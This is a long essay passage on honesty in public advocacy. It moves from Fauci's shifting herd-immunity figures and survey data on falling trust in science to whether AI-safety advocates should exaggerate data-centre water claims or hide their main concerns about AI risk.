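A less famous episode from the same year, involving herd immunity, is a clearer example of shading the truth. A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that an infection can't keep spreading. If *R* is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, the spread starts to shrink once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. This threshold is 75% if *R* is 4 and 90% if *R* is 10. No vaccine protects everyone who takes it, so if one works for 95% of people, officials must divide the threshold by 0.95 to find how many people need to take it. That is about 70% of the population if *R* is 3 and about 84% if *R* is 5.

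Nobody knew *R* precisely for the new virus, so an honest expert could have given a wide range. Early in 2020 Fauci tended to say 60% to 70%. The Harvard Gazette (2020) reported that at a Harvard event in December, he suggested that vaccinating 75% or 80% of people might produce enough immunity. Governing (2020) recorded him saying 75% to 85% on 15 December.

*The New York Times* published an interview with Fauci on 24 December, and *Fauci: Herd immunity could require nearly 90% to get coronavirus vaccine* (2020) quotes the passage that caused trouble. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he was saying herd immunity would require 70% to 75%. When newer surveys showed that 60% or more would take it, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80% and 85%. He also told the paper that nobody really knew the number and that he thought the real range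 was 70% to 90%, but he was not going to say 90%.

Three days later, a presenter on CNN's *State of the Union* (2020) read Fauci the quotation and asked why he had not been straight with the American people. Fauci replied that it wasn't a matter of being straight, because the figures were "pure estimates". He said he had started from measles, where outbreaks begin when vaccination falls below 90%, and had assumed that the coronavirus would need a slightly lower rate because it was less contagious. The presenter then asked whether he had based his recommendation on polls and what people could accept. "No, I mean, it's a bit of that," he said. He said he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated, and called the number a "guesstimate".

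A post on the blog DNA Science defends the increase by arguing that new variants of the virus spread more easily, which raises *R* and therefore the threshold. A higher *R* does raise the threshold, but that was not the reason Fauci gave when CNN asked him.

Each of his figures was defensible, since each fell within or near the range he thought possible, but the change between them was misleading. People who heard 70% and later 85% would suppose that scientists had learned something about the virus, when part of the reason was a shift in public opinion about vaccines. If he expected people to draw that conclusion, he was using misleading truths. With masks, anyone who watched the *60 Minutes* interview knew that officials were worried about supplies, but nobody hearing the herd-immunity figures could have guessed that polls had affected them. Once people know this, they can't tell how much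 of any figure he gives is an estimate and how much is encouragement.

Fauci gave CNN no evidence that the lower figure had persuaded anyone to take the vaccine. The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn't Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* reports that he later dropped the idea of a target, telling the *Times* that people had become confused about "this mystical level of herd immunity, whatever that number is".

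### How far did trust fall?

The largest fall appears in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 582,634 responses from 443,455 American adults across 24 rounds of an internet survey. The share who said they had a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and trust fell in every social group the researchers examined.

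Part of that fall may come from a change in the survey question. Until August 2022 the survey asked whether people trusted doctors and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak properly, and afterwards whether they trusted them "to do what is right". The researchers gave both versions to 4,001 people and found that the answers were strongly correlated, at 0.76. That means people who reported more trust on one version tended to report more on the other, but one version could still produce lower trust overall. The headline figure also counts only people who had a lot of trust. In mid-2023 that was 42% of the sample, while another 47% had some trust and fewer than 3% had none.

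Pew Research Center has asked a steadier question since 2016, about confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026) gives these figures, the latest of which come from 2,565 adults:

| Survey | A great deal of confidence | A fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 21% | 55% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 51% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 48% |
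| November 2020 | 39% | 45% |
| November–December 2021 | 29% | 49% |
| September 2022 | 28% | 49% |
| September–October 2023 | 23% | 50% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 51% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 49% |

Confidence fell by about 14 points between April 2020 and 2023 and has recovered slightly since. In October 2025 it was well below its level just before the pandemic but about the same as in 2016.

The timing doesn't fit well with the claim that the mask lie reduced trust in scientists. By November 2020, officials had reversed their advice and Fauci had given his explanation, but the share of people with a great deal of confidence in scientists was the same as in April. It fell sharply over the following year, after the herd-immunity interview but also after the vaccine campaign began and a new president took office. An accusation of lying does take time to spread, but with such a delay, many other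 things could have caused the drop.

### What else could explain the fall?

Trust fell even in people who had given no medical advice. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports that confidence declined between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups Pew asked about. In Pew's data, confidence in school principals fell about 17 points between April 2020 and 2023, more than confidence in scientists did, and confidence in police officers fell about 9. Something was lowering Americans' trust in institutions generally, so anyone who looked only at scientists would wrongly attribute the whole decline to how people judged scientists.

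Party politics affected trust in scientists in particular. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in them fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. In October 2025 it was 65%, against 90% among Democrats. Members of both parties had heard the same advice from the same officials, so the advice alone can't explain the gap. On the day the CDC recommended masks, President Trump said he would not wear one, and from then on Republicans had reason to see masks as political. Republicans may have heard more about officials' dishonesty and reacted to that, in which case deception would have damaged trust through partisanship. The surveys can't distinguish this from simple party loyalty.

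Mask mandates are another possible cause of the loss of trust. Thirty-nine states had one at some point, and someone who hated the requirement might trust scientists less even if every official had been frank about the evidence. Honest reversals can also reduce trust. If officials had believed in February that masks were useless and changed their minds in March after learning that people without symptoms could spread the virus, few people could have distinguished that change of advice from one that followed a lie.

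Trust also fell worldwide. The Wellcome Global Monitor surveyed more than 140,000 adults. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that 77% had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, with the steepest recent falls among people who were struggling financially. Fauci's remarks can hardly have caused much of this global decline. In the United States, some of the latest losses have a different source. Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies fell during 2025, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took charge of them, while confidence in people's own healthcare providers stayed high.

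A few researchers asked people why they were distrustful. Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals, and 35% of the answers were about putting money before patients, while 27.5% were about poor or negligent care. Only 13.5% were about outside influence and agendas, the theme closest to complaints about officials. But the question was about doctors, so people who were angry with the CDC may have had no reason to mention it.

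*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* comes closer, with a study of 763 people who were hesitant about covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that how scientists and politicians had talked about covid had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these complained that the communication was incomprehensible, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as uncertainties and harms. People are often wrong about what changed their minds, and hesitant people have a motive to blame officials. Even so, they complained mostly about confusion and omission, which fits what officials did in early 2020 better than an accusation of outright lying would.

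### What happens when researchers vary the candour?

Experiments can separate the effect of candour from the effects of political party and everything else that happened in 2020, because researchers randomly assign who gets the frank message. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government representative's announcement about how well covid vaccines worked, in a version that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Intention to get vaccinated fell by about a third of a standard deviation more among people who had read the certain version, and their trust in the government also fell more.

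This resembles the mask case, since contrary evidence emerged after a confident official statement. It does not show that the confident announcement would have been a mistake regardless of what happened next. Sounding certain might still help an official who is sure that nobody will contradict him, though with a new disease contrary evidence nearly always emerges. The people whose trust fell further may also have started with more of it.

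In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described either good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

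Officials therefore have reason to worry that frankness will put people off, because a health agency that discloses a vaccine's faults may lose some patients in the short term. However, the experiment suggests that vagueness, the usual way of avoiding this loss, doesn't work. In the break-even formula for a lie, the gain from hiding the bad news would be close to zero, so even a small chance of exposure would outweigh it. Falsely claiming that the vaccine had no faults might have persuaded more people, but the researchers did not test this.

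Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust even less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, on subjects including immigration and global warming. Readers noticed when a figure was uncertain, but their trust in it and its source fell only slightly. Most of that loss occurred when the writer expressed the uncertainty in words. A numerical range did little harm, so Fauci could probably have said "70 to 90 per cent, and we don't know" from the start without losing many listeners' trust.

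Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In March 2021, 17 European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine while they investigated reports of blood clots. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* examined survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 28 countries during those weeks. It found that the controversy added relatively little to people's reluctance, which had been growing since vaccination began. Sandman thinks that similar American pauses increased hesitancy more than they built credibility, but that officials still had to be open because trying to hide the side effects would have failed.

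### The deceptions nobody hears about

Sandman knew from experience how easily such attempts can succeed. In 1981 he volunteered with a state chapter of the American Cancer Society, which was trying to sell companies programmes to help employees stop smoking. The chapter commissioned a study to show how much smokers cost their employers. It found that smokers saved companies money, because they died sooner after retirement and so used less of their pensions and healthcare. The chapter suppressed the result and kept telling companies that the programmes would save them money. Sandman argued unsuccessfully for dropping the claim.

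He thinks this is normal. In his account, public-health officials first decide what people should do, then what to tell them to get them to do it. They prefer careful half-truths to lies and don't consider themselves dishonest, because their intentions are good. He thinks the mask case was unusual only because officials soon had to reverse their advice, Fauci admitted the reason, and trust fell as a result.

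Some of Sandman's other examples are weaker. He argues that in a highly vaccinated country, the measles vaccine is riskier for an individual child than going without it, and that doctors hide this from parents. He compares 15 cases of pneumonia a year (one in 20 of 300 measles cases) with 50 severe allergic reactions (one in 200,000 of ten million vaccine doses). But measles cases are concentrated among unvaccinated children, so dividing the danger among all children understates it for those whose parents refuse the vaccine. His conclusion also depended on measles staying rare. Gale reports almost 3,900 American cases so far in 2026, which by Sandman's method means about 195 cases of pneumonia. Doctors who kept quiet about his calculation may have had better reasons than he allows.

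He is also judging officials' motives from outside when he says they shaped advice on boosters or mask rules to encourage vaccination. Still, he worked with such people for four decades, and the cancer-society story is first-hand. If he is even partly right, famous cases like the masks are an unrepresentative sample, because people can't study deceptions that were never exposed.

Suppose historians know of 20 public-health lies that came out. If officials told 25 lies in total, 80% came out, and lying was a very bad bet. If they told 1,000, only 2% came out. That is far below the 10% limit in the earlier example of an advocate with a reputation to protect, so on those figures the average lie was worth telling. We can't tell from the 20 known lies which case is closer to the truth. Sandman's clients made this argument when he warned them that they were eroding trust. They said their half-truths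 saved lives they could document, and he concedes that before covid he had little evidence for his warning.

The clients' evidence also can't show whether a campaign that saved lives with a half-truth would have saved nearly as many by telling the whole truth. The cancer society, for instance, could have asked companies to help their employees live longer without claiming that it would save money. Some companies would surely have refused, but nobody found out how many.

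Deception can also do harm without being exposed. Sandman criticizes the CDC's decision in May 2021 to tell vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks, which was made partly in the hope of tempting others to get vaccinated. According to him, many unvaccinated people took their masks off too. If so, the plan failed without anyone having to expose it. The experiment by Petersen and colleagues is more useful here than any scandal, because the researchers knew exactly who had read the vague message. Those readers trusted the authorities less, even though nobody told them that anything was missing. Some hidden deceptions may therefore already be reducing trust, though a skilful lie might make readers less suspicious than a vague paragraph does.

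Sandman had trouble publishing this argument. Several editors rejected it and told him they feared that opponents of vaccination would use it. One admitted that she too was putting health ahead of truth.

### Where AI advocates are in a different position

Advocates who warn about AI have no official authority, so they have less to gain from a deception than Fauci did. When the CDC recommended masks, businesses, schools and state governments soon changed their rules. A frightening claim from an AI-safety group has to persuade legislators who are also hearing from AI companies. Officials also often control the evidence. In February 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the CDC was not publishing large portions of the covid data it collected. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so they are well placed to disprove an incident that an advocate invents.

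Exposure would also hurt an AI advocate differently, because her influence depends entirely on what people think of her. Fauci's came partly from his office, and he kept it. Three days after the *Times* interview appeared, he was on CNN as the incoming chief medical adviser to the president-elect. But the public depends less on the advocate. In the study by Perlis and colleagues, people with a lot of trust in doctors had about five times the odds of being vaccinated against covid as people with none, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Distrust may be partly a sign of other attitudes, but if it keeps people from getting vaccinated, it can kill them. People who stop listening to an AI advocate face no such immediate risk.

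The herd-immunity case is the one she is most likely to repeat. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 20% and 60%. She tells legislators 20%, because she expects them to laugh at anything higher. A year later, polls show that voters have become more worried, so she says 50%. Both figures are within her range, but the legislators will assume that she has new evidence about AI. If she then explains in an interview that she had been waiting until people were ready, they will wonder whether she is shading the new figure too.

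She could give the whole range from the beginning, and the experiments on uncertainty suggest that this would reduce trust in her only slightly. But the experiments may not fully apply to her. Fauci could point to decades of experience with measles, while estimates of the danger from AI are largely judgments about something that has never happened. If she gives a range from 20% to 60%, a legislator might reasonably conclude that she doesn't know.

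How much trust an advocate starts with depends on how the public sees her. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), 33% of American adults said they had confidence in technology leaders, the lowest share for any group in that survey. In October 2025, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. An advocate who speaks as a scientist therefore starts with much more trust than the executives she argues with. She would risk that advantage if she exaggerated, and she may not have it at all if voters see her as part of the technology industry.

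## Would false claims about data centres slow AI development?

Many people believe that data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, are draining the water supply. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* reports a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which roughly 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their community, with water and energy use tied as their top concerns. Some popular claims about data centres' water use are badly wrong. An advocate who fears extinction and wants to slow AI could repeat these claims, ignore them or correct them. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., and is very worried about advanced AI, has become well known for correcting them.

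### How much water do data centres use?

According to one popular statistic, writing an email with AI uses a whole bottle of water. Molly Taft explains in an article for *Wired*, republished by Undark (2025), why outsiders can hardly check such a figure. The amount depends on the weather, the cooling equipment and whether one counts the water used to generate the electricity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put an average ChatGPT query at about one fifteenth of a teaspoon, or roughly 1/1,500 of a half-litre bottle. But he did not define an average query or say whether he had included the water used to train the model.

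National totals are more certain. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023. That was roughly 0.2% of the country's daily consumption of about 132 billion gallons, and most of those data centres served the rest of the internet rather than AI. The newsletter Debate Arguments gives 17 billion gallons for direct cooling in 2023, or about 47 million a day, so most of Masley's figure is probably water used to generate electricity. Some researchers would exclude that water because people rarely count it when they discuss other industries.

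Campaigners usually talk about individual data centres. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* describes one data centre as using as much water as a city of 50,000 people. The Google site that uses the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, or 54 gallons for each person in a city that size. The comparison is about right for an extreme case, but most of Google's data centres use much less. Someone who knew this and still presented the comparison as typical would be using a misleading truth.

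The industry can mislead people with true figures too. In an opinion piece for Fox News, the leaders of an industry group called data centres' water use "minimal" and less than that of America's golf courses. The comparison holds nationally. According to figures in Undark, the country's 16,000 courses could use at least 1.6 billion gallons a day. But people in a dry valley can't use a national comparison to judge the effect on their aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University, says in the Undark article that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis, but that building them in places already short of water will be "a big problem".

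### A thousandfold error in Chile

The most famous false number comes from *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Masley checked the endnote in November 2025 and found that it listed the residents' consumption as 5,097,946 litres in 2019. That is about 0.16 litres per person per day, at most a tenth of what an adult needs to drink to stay alive.

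The local water agency supplied the figure in response to a freedom-of-information request. Hao (2025) explains that the agency wrote litres in its document when it should have written cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. In the comments under Masley's post, she wrote that the number had seemed strange to her before publication and that a Chilean colleague had asked the agency about the units. The agency never replied, but Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story corroborated the number, so she used it.

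| Version | Data centre, litres a year | Residents, litres a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 5.33 billion (maximum) | 5.1 million | 1,045 |
| Corrected units | 5.33 billion (maximum) | 5.1 billion | 1.045 |
| Masley's guess at normal use | About 1.1 billion | 5.1 billion | About 0.2 |

They still disagree about the last row. Google's environmental report gave 169 litres a second, which was the most the site could draw. Masley points out that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same maximum and used only about a fifth of it. He estimates that the Chilean site would have added 3% to demand on a water system that also serves neighbouring areas. (He also makes an arithmetic error, converting 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year instead of 1.39 billion, but either figure rounds to 3%.) Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed discount for an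 unbuilt site, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it requested 48% more for three data centres in Spain. Her corrected sentence says that the site "could use" more than the residents do, which is accurate, though readers might mistake the maximum for a forecast.

Hao also changed "consume" to "use" in a passage saying that AI could consume up to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had estimated how much water data centres and power stations would withdraw, and power stations return most of what they withdraw. The amount lost to evaporation was about a tenth as large.

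Hao did not lie or deceive under the definitions of those terms. She tried to check the number with the agency, which didn't reply, though dividing it by the population would have been a better check. She later took full responsibility, and Masley praised her for being direct. One commenter thought her first reply avoided admitting the mistake, while another thought she was right to explain how it happened and promise to investigate.

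The article in Undark accepted the correction but added that a plan for a single building to use more water than a whole town's residents was "nothing to sneeze at". Chile was nearing its fifteenth year of drought. Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer, so the opponents had a good case without the thousandfold error. One commenter under Masley's post thought the true figure was more worrying, because a water system that could supply a thousand towns could easily supply one more, while a system built for one town might not be able to supply a second.

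The title of Masley's main post on the subject, "The AI Water Issue Is Fake", is also too strong for places like Santiago. His corrections have nevertheless made him well known. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast introduced him as the most influential debunker of data-centre myths (Bateman and Masley, 2026).

### Why would someone who fears AI defend data centres?

People often ask Masley why he doesn't let the false claims stand, since they turn the public against AI companies. He answered in a 2026 essay that he thinks the backlash against data centres is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he calls his opinions "not-super-confident". To his knowledge, no AI-safety group uses the false statistics, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

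He argues that companies blocked in one county can usually build in another, because a data centre for training mostly needs power and empty land, and America has plenty of both. He also thinks local bans miss the computers used to train the most advanced models. Companies train these models at perhaps a dozen large campuses, and he knows of no successful campaign against any of them. Blocking other sites makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users but leaves the training he fears mostly unaffected. The models would then keep improving while the public had less experience of what they could do.

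This last step is less certain than the rest. Companies pay for training partly with revenue from users, so a shortage of computers to serve users could eventually reduce training. But a company that is short of computers could instead serve fewer users and keep its training on schedule.

Masley also suspects that voters would consider a candidate who wants to ban data centres tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes. He worries that a politician who had won a moratorium could claim to have dealt with the problem, and that a later bill to regulate the models themselves might look unnecessary. He admits that he doesn't know whether this will happen, and the public might want both the rules and the ban.

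Masley also worries that false environmental claims make people think AI is useless. People who believe that every prompt wastes a bottle of water find it hard to believe that the prompt also does something powerful. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought chatbots were so bad for the environment. These people never see how fast the models improve, which he thinks is the easiest way to start taking the danger seriously. A campaigner who repeated the water claims might therefore persuade people to oppose a data centre but make them less receptive to the argument about extinction.

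### How long would a state ban delay AI?

Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds any of the blocked data centres elsewhere, which overstates the delay.

A rough calculation shows how the delay could be as short as 5 to 10 hours. Suppose the computing power available for AI would double in a year, and one state would host 2% of the addition. If the state bans that construction and nobody replaces it, the year ends with 1% less computing power than it otherwise would. At that rate of growth, companies would make up the difference in about five days. To get 5 to 10 hours, one has to assume that only 4% to 8% of a delay in computing power becomes a delay in AI progress.

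This estimate could be about right, because companies can prioritise training over serving users, and researchers find better methods that need no extra computers. It could also be too low, since researchers need computers to test those methods. The delay depends, too, on which state imposes the ban. A ban in a state that would have hosted 20% of the added capacity would set computing power back by about 55 days and, on the same assumption, AI by two to four days. Even on a much larger estimate, a ban in a single state would delay AI only briefly.

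A consequentialist can still put a high value on ten hours of delay. Suppose a full year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ten hours would then save about 90,000 lives in expectation, and a false water claim that made the ban 1% more likely would save about 900. But suppose the claim also distracted voters from a law on testing AI models that would itself cut the risk by one percentage point. The claim would then do more harm than good if it lowered the law's chances by more than about one in 88,000, so Masley's fear about symbolic policy needs to be only very slightly justified for the claim to be a mistake. Nobody can measure whether a claim raises or lowers a law's chances by so little.

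### Lying about water in a debate about extinction

Masley also makes an argument that does not depend on how many hours a ban would delay AI development. He asks readers to imagine living in the 1930s, just after the discovery of the neutron, and working out that nuclear weapons may be possible. They could use rhetorical tricks to make everyone accept their account of the danger, but people with different accounts would have just as good a reason to do the same. The public would split into hostile groups that no longer listened to one another, and when the weapons arrived, people would be too committed to their own side to adjust. This extends Alexander's point about methods that work equally well for either side by adding that the tricks also damage the debate everyone will need later.

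He thinks honesty about small matters is especially important when the subject is AI. Advocates are asking strangers to believe something that sounds like science fiction, and people know that extreme beliefs can serve as excuses for breaking ordinary rules. If listeners catch an advocate distorting a simple fact about water, they may decide that her belief about extinction is such an excuse, or that she has stopped caring whether it is true. Since they can't check the chance of extinction, it is reasonable for them to judge her on the water figure, which they can check, as Masley did by dividing by 88,000.

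Bad statistics may also attract the wrong allies. People judging AI risk have to be willing to change their minds on unclear evidence, and Masley thinks those who joined because of a false number and won't question it will be bad at this. He objects to using the water claims to recruit people, though he doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed them. At one public discussion, a panellist asked whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon", although Masley had been worrying about AI since 2016. The question would have been harder to answer if advocates had been repeating the bottle-of-water story.

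It is unclear how much the public rewards this kind of care. A commenter who admired the essay doubted that the public rewards it much, since people make up stories about effective altruists whatever effective altruists say. He thought a long record of honesty mattered more with influential people who had followed the arguments closely. Masley is unusually open about his motives, and says his whole argument might come from a wish to make his views on data centres fit with his views on AI safety.

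### What have opponents blocked so far?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that local opposition is more than a nuisance. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the total value of affected projects for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Later in 2026, Techstrong.it reported that more than 500 towns and counties had adopted bans or restrictions.

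At the state level, New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest data centres. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that in August the governor of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving data centres seeking grid connections until the state had finished an audit. Such an order could block a training campus as easily as any other site, so it may test Masley's claim that opponents miss the computers that matter.

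The dollar figures combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and a company may finish a delayed project or move a blocked one. Causes are also hard to separate. In Rogelberg's main example, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt site in North Carolina after protests and petitions, but it blamed changes to zoning rules. Old power grids also delay projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly six gigawatts of data centres came online in 2025, about 24 times the size of the North Carolina project. At that time, the research firm Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects.

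There is some evidence that developers blocked in one place build in another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that some developers respond to local bans by moving to neighbouring districts with weaker protections, and mentions a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. The institute uses this to argue for a federal moratorium, so it has a reason to stress how easily companies get around local bans, though the Memphis project is a concrete example. The same thing happens between countries. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, companies kept building in the region, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

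Masley takes the companies' modest spending against the backlash as a sign that it doesn't worry them much, but that looked doubtful by August. *Clearly, people hate data centers* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Altman conceding the point in its title. Developers have begun suing to overturn local refusals, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each launched efforts to justify their water use. The companies' worry doesn't show that the backlash has slowed them down, but developers would not sue over sites they could replace at no cost.

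### What if the backlash leads to a national halt?

The strongest reply to Masley is that local bans add up. A company that one county turns away can build in the next, but this gets harder as more counties and states refuse, and a federal moratorium would stop it from building anywhere in the country. Masley himself names this as the main way he could be badly wrong. He thinks a national moratorium, together with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up, might be good policy. An advocate could therefore argue that a false claim about water is worth spreading if it helps build a movement that wins a national moratorium, even if one state's ban gains only hours.

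But the water claim supports only part of what she wants. It gives legislators no reason to add export controls, because chips in a Chinese data centre don't use American water. Companies could also easily meet the objection by switching to cooling systems that use less water and more electricity. A data-centre developer told Axios that the public had already made water-based cooling unacceptable, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, claims its newest technology largely solves the water problem. Food & Water Watch's *Don't Be Fooled! 7 Data Center Greenwashing Lies* calls some of these promises a marketing gimmick. But if companies kept even half of them, voters who had supported the halt to save water would have little reason to renew it, and training could resume as before.

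It is also unclear how much opposition the false claims create. Masley thinks the polls show that people are angry about the effects they believe data centres have, and that few mention anything like a fear of losing control of AI. If he is right, false beliefs about water turn people against data centres, and an advocate who spread them might turn more people against them. Sarah Porter, who directs a water-policy centre at Arizona State University, told Axios that worries about water largely stand in for worries about a fast-growing industry. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* makes a similar argument. If they are right, most opponents would stay opposed after hearing the true figures, so spreading false ones would achieve very little. Each explanation is probably true of some opponents.

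### Local objections that need no exaggeration

Opponents of a data centre often have a sound case. Debate Arguments considers electricity prices the movement's strongest argument. In the region served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, the price of reserving generating capacity rose nearly tenfold in two years, and data centres caused most of the increase. Secrecy is another fair complaint. An Oregon city spent months in a legal fight with a newspaper to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. When people can't get the real figure, they tend to believe whatever figure they hear.

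Masley thinks most communities would accept data centres if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. That may be true, but informed residents can still reasonably refuse, especially where water is scarce or where they would bear the pollution without sharing in the profits.

People living near the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI already had an unusually high risk of cancer, and they feared that its turbines would make the air worse. According to Brookings, a community group began monitoring the pollution itself, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company. Masley says that companies train their most powerful models far from angry neighbours, with Memphis the one exception. Local opposition therefore has the best chance of affecting this training in Memphis, where the main complaint is about air pollution, and an advocate could support that complaint without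 saying anything false.

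## Is it deceptive to hide the main worry behind a more popular one?

Suppose an advocate whose main worry is that AI will kill everyone joins Memphis residents in objecting to xAI's turbines. She can describe the pollution accurately and still mislead them about why she came. AI-safety advocates argue about this kind of concealment much more than about made-up incidents, because some of them defend it as good tactics.

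### The case against being tactical

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, attacked the practice in October 2023. Leahy ran an AI company, Conjecture, at the time, and Alfour worked with him. They had talked to AI-safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They wrote that too many of these people thought a halt would be great but wasn't going to happen. These people believed that asking for one would make them look extreme, and that politicians would then ignore their more modest proposals too. They concluded that they should avoid outright lies but stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme.

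Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels to her. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to test its models as they become more capable and to pause if it can't make them safe. They thought many people in AI safety were praising these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop all AGI progress.

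Leahy and Alfour also complained about the effect on people who did call for a stop. They could name few who had done so consistently in public, chiefly Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares has since urged other advocates to be equally candid. Leahy and Alfour had often heard that their view was a minority opinion even within AI safety, and companies racing to build AGI used this against them.

For example, suppose 60 of the 100 experts who advise legislators would like AGI progress to stop, but 54 of them say only that companies should test their models. A legislator who hears from all 100 will count six supporters of a stop and take them for a fringe. Each of the 54 can see this, so each has a good reason to stay quiet, mainly because the other 53 are quiet. If they all spoke at once, none of them would look extreme. This is the strongest part of the essay, but it depends on how many experts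 hold the hidden belief. If only ten of the 100 would like a stop, the legislator's count of six would be close to the truth.

The essay is less persuasive when it accuses people who conceal their beliefs to gain influence of "lying for personal gain". One commenter objected that someone who wants influence in order to save everybody isn't seeking personal gain in the ordinary sense. Alfour replied that some means, such as raising the standard of debate, benefit everyone, while others benefit the person who uses them, whatever that person's final aim. The argument about corrupted judgement partly supports him, since people who enjoy influence will too readily conclude that the world needs them to have more. That gives them a reason to check their motives, but an outsider can't infer from it what those motives are.

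### What did the accused people believe?

The essay said the loudest silence was that of Paul Christiano, who proposed the integrity test for consequentialists. He ran the Alignment Research Center, which had promoted responsible scaling policies. Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that catastrophe would be less likely if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

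A campaign against the policies Christiano supported provided evidence that he had not kept his estimates of AI risk secret. That month a truck had been circling London's Parliament Square with a video in which he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Control AI, the group behind the truck, had not named anyone on its website. The site later identified its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection they had to the campaign.

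The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed Leahy and Alfour's claim that many in AI safety privately agreed that everyone had more than a 10% chance of dying unless AGI progress stopped. Greenblatt, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, said that many of the other people accused thought different policies could bring the risk below 10%. He himself thought that well-designed scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them, could bring it below 5%. He also said that many researchers doubted that pausing the training of larger models would help, and thought that halting production of the chips would work but would be extremely hard to arrange. On his account, the people accused endorsed scaling policies because they believed in them.

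Greenblatt still agreed with the essay that people should state their views on AI risk clearly, and he called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

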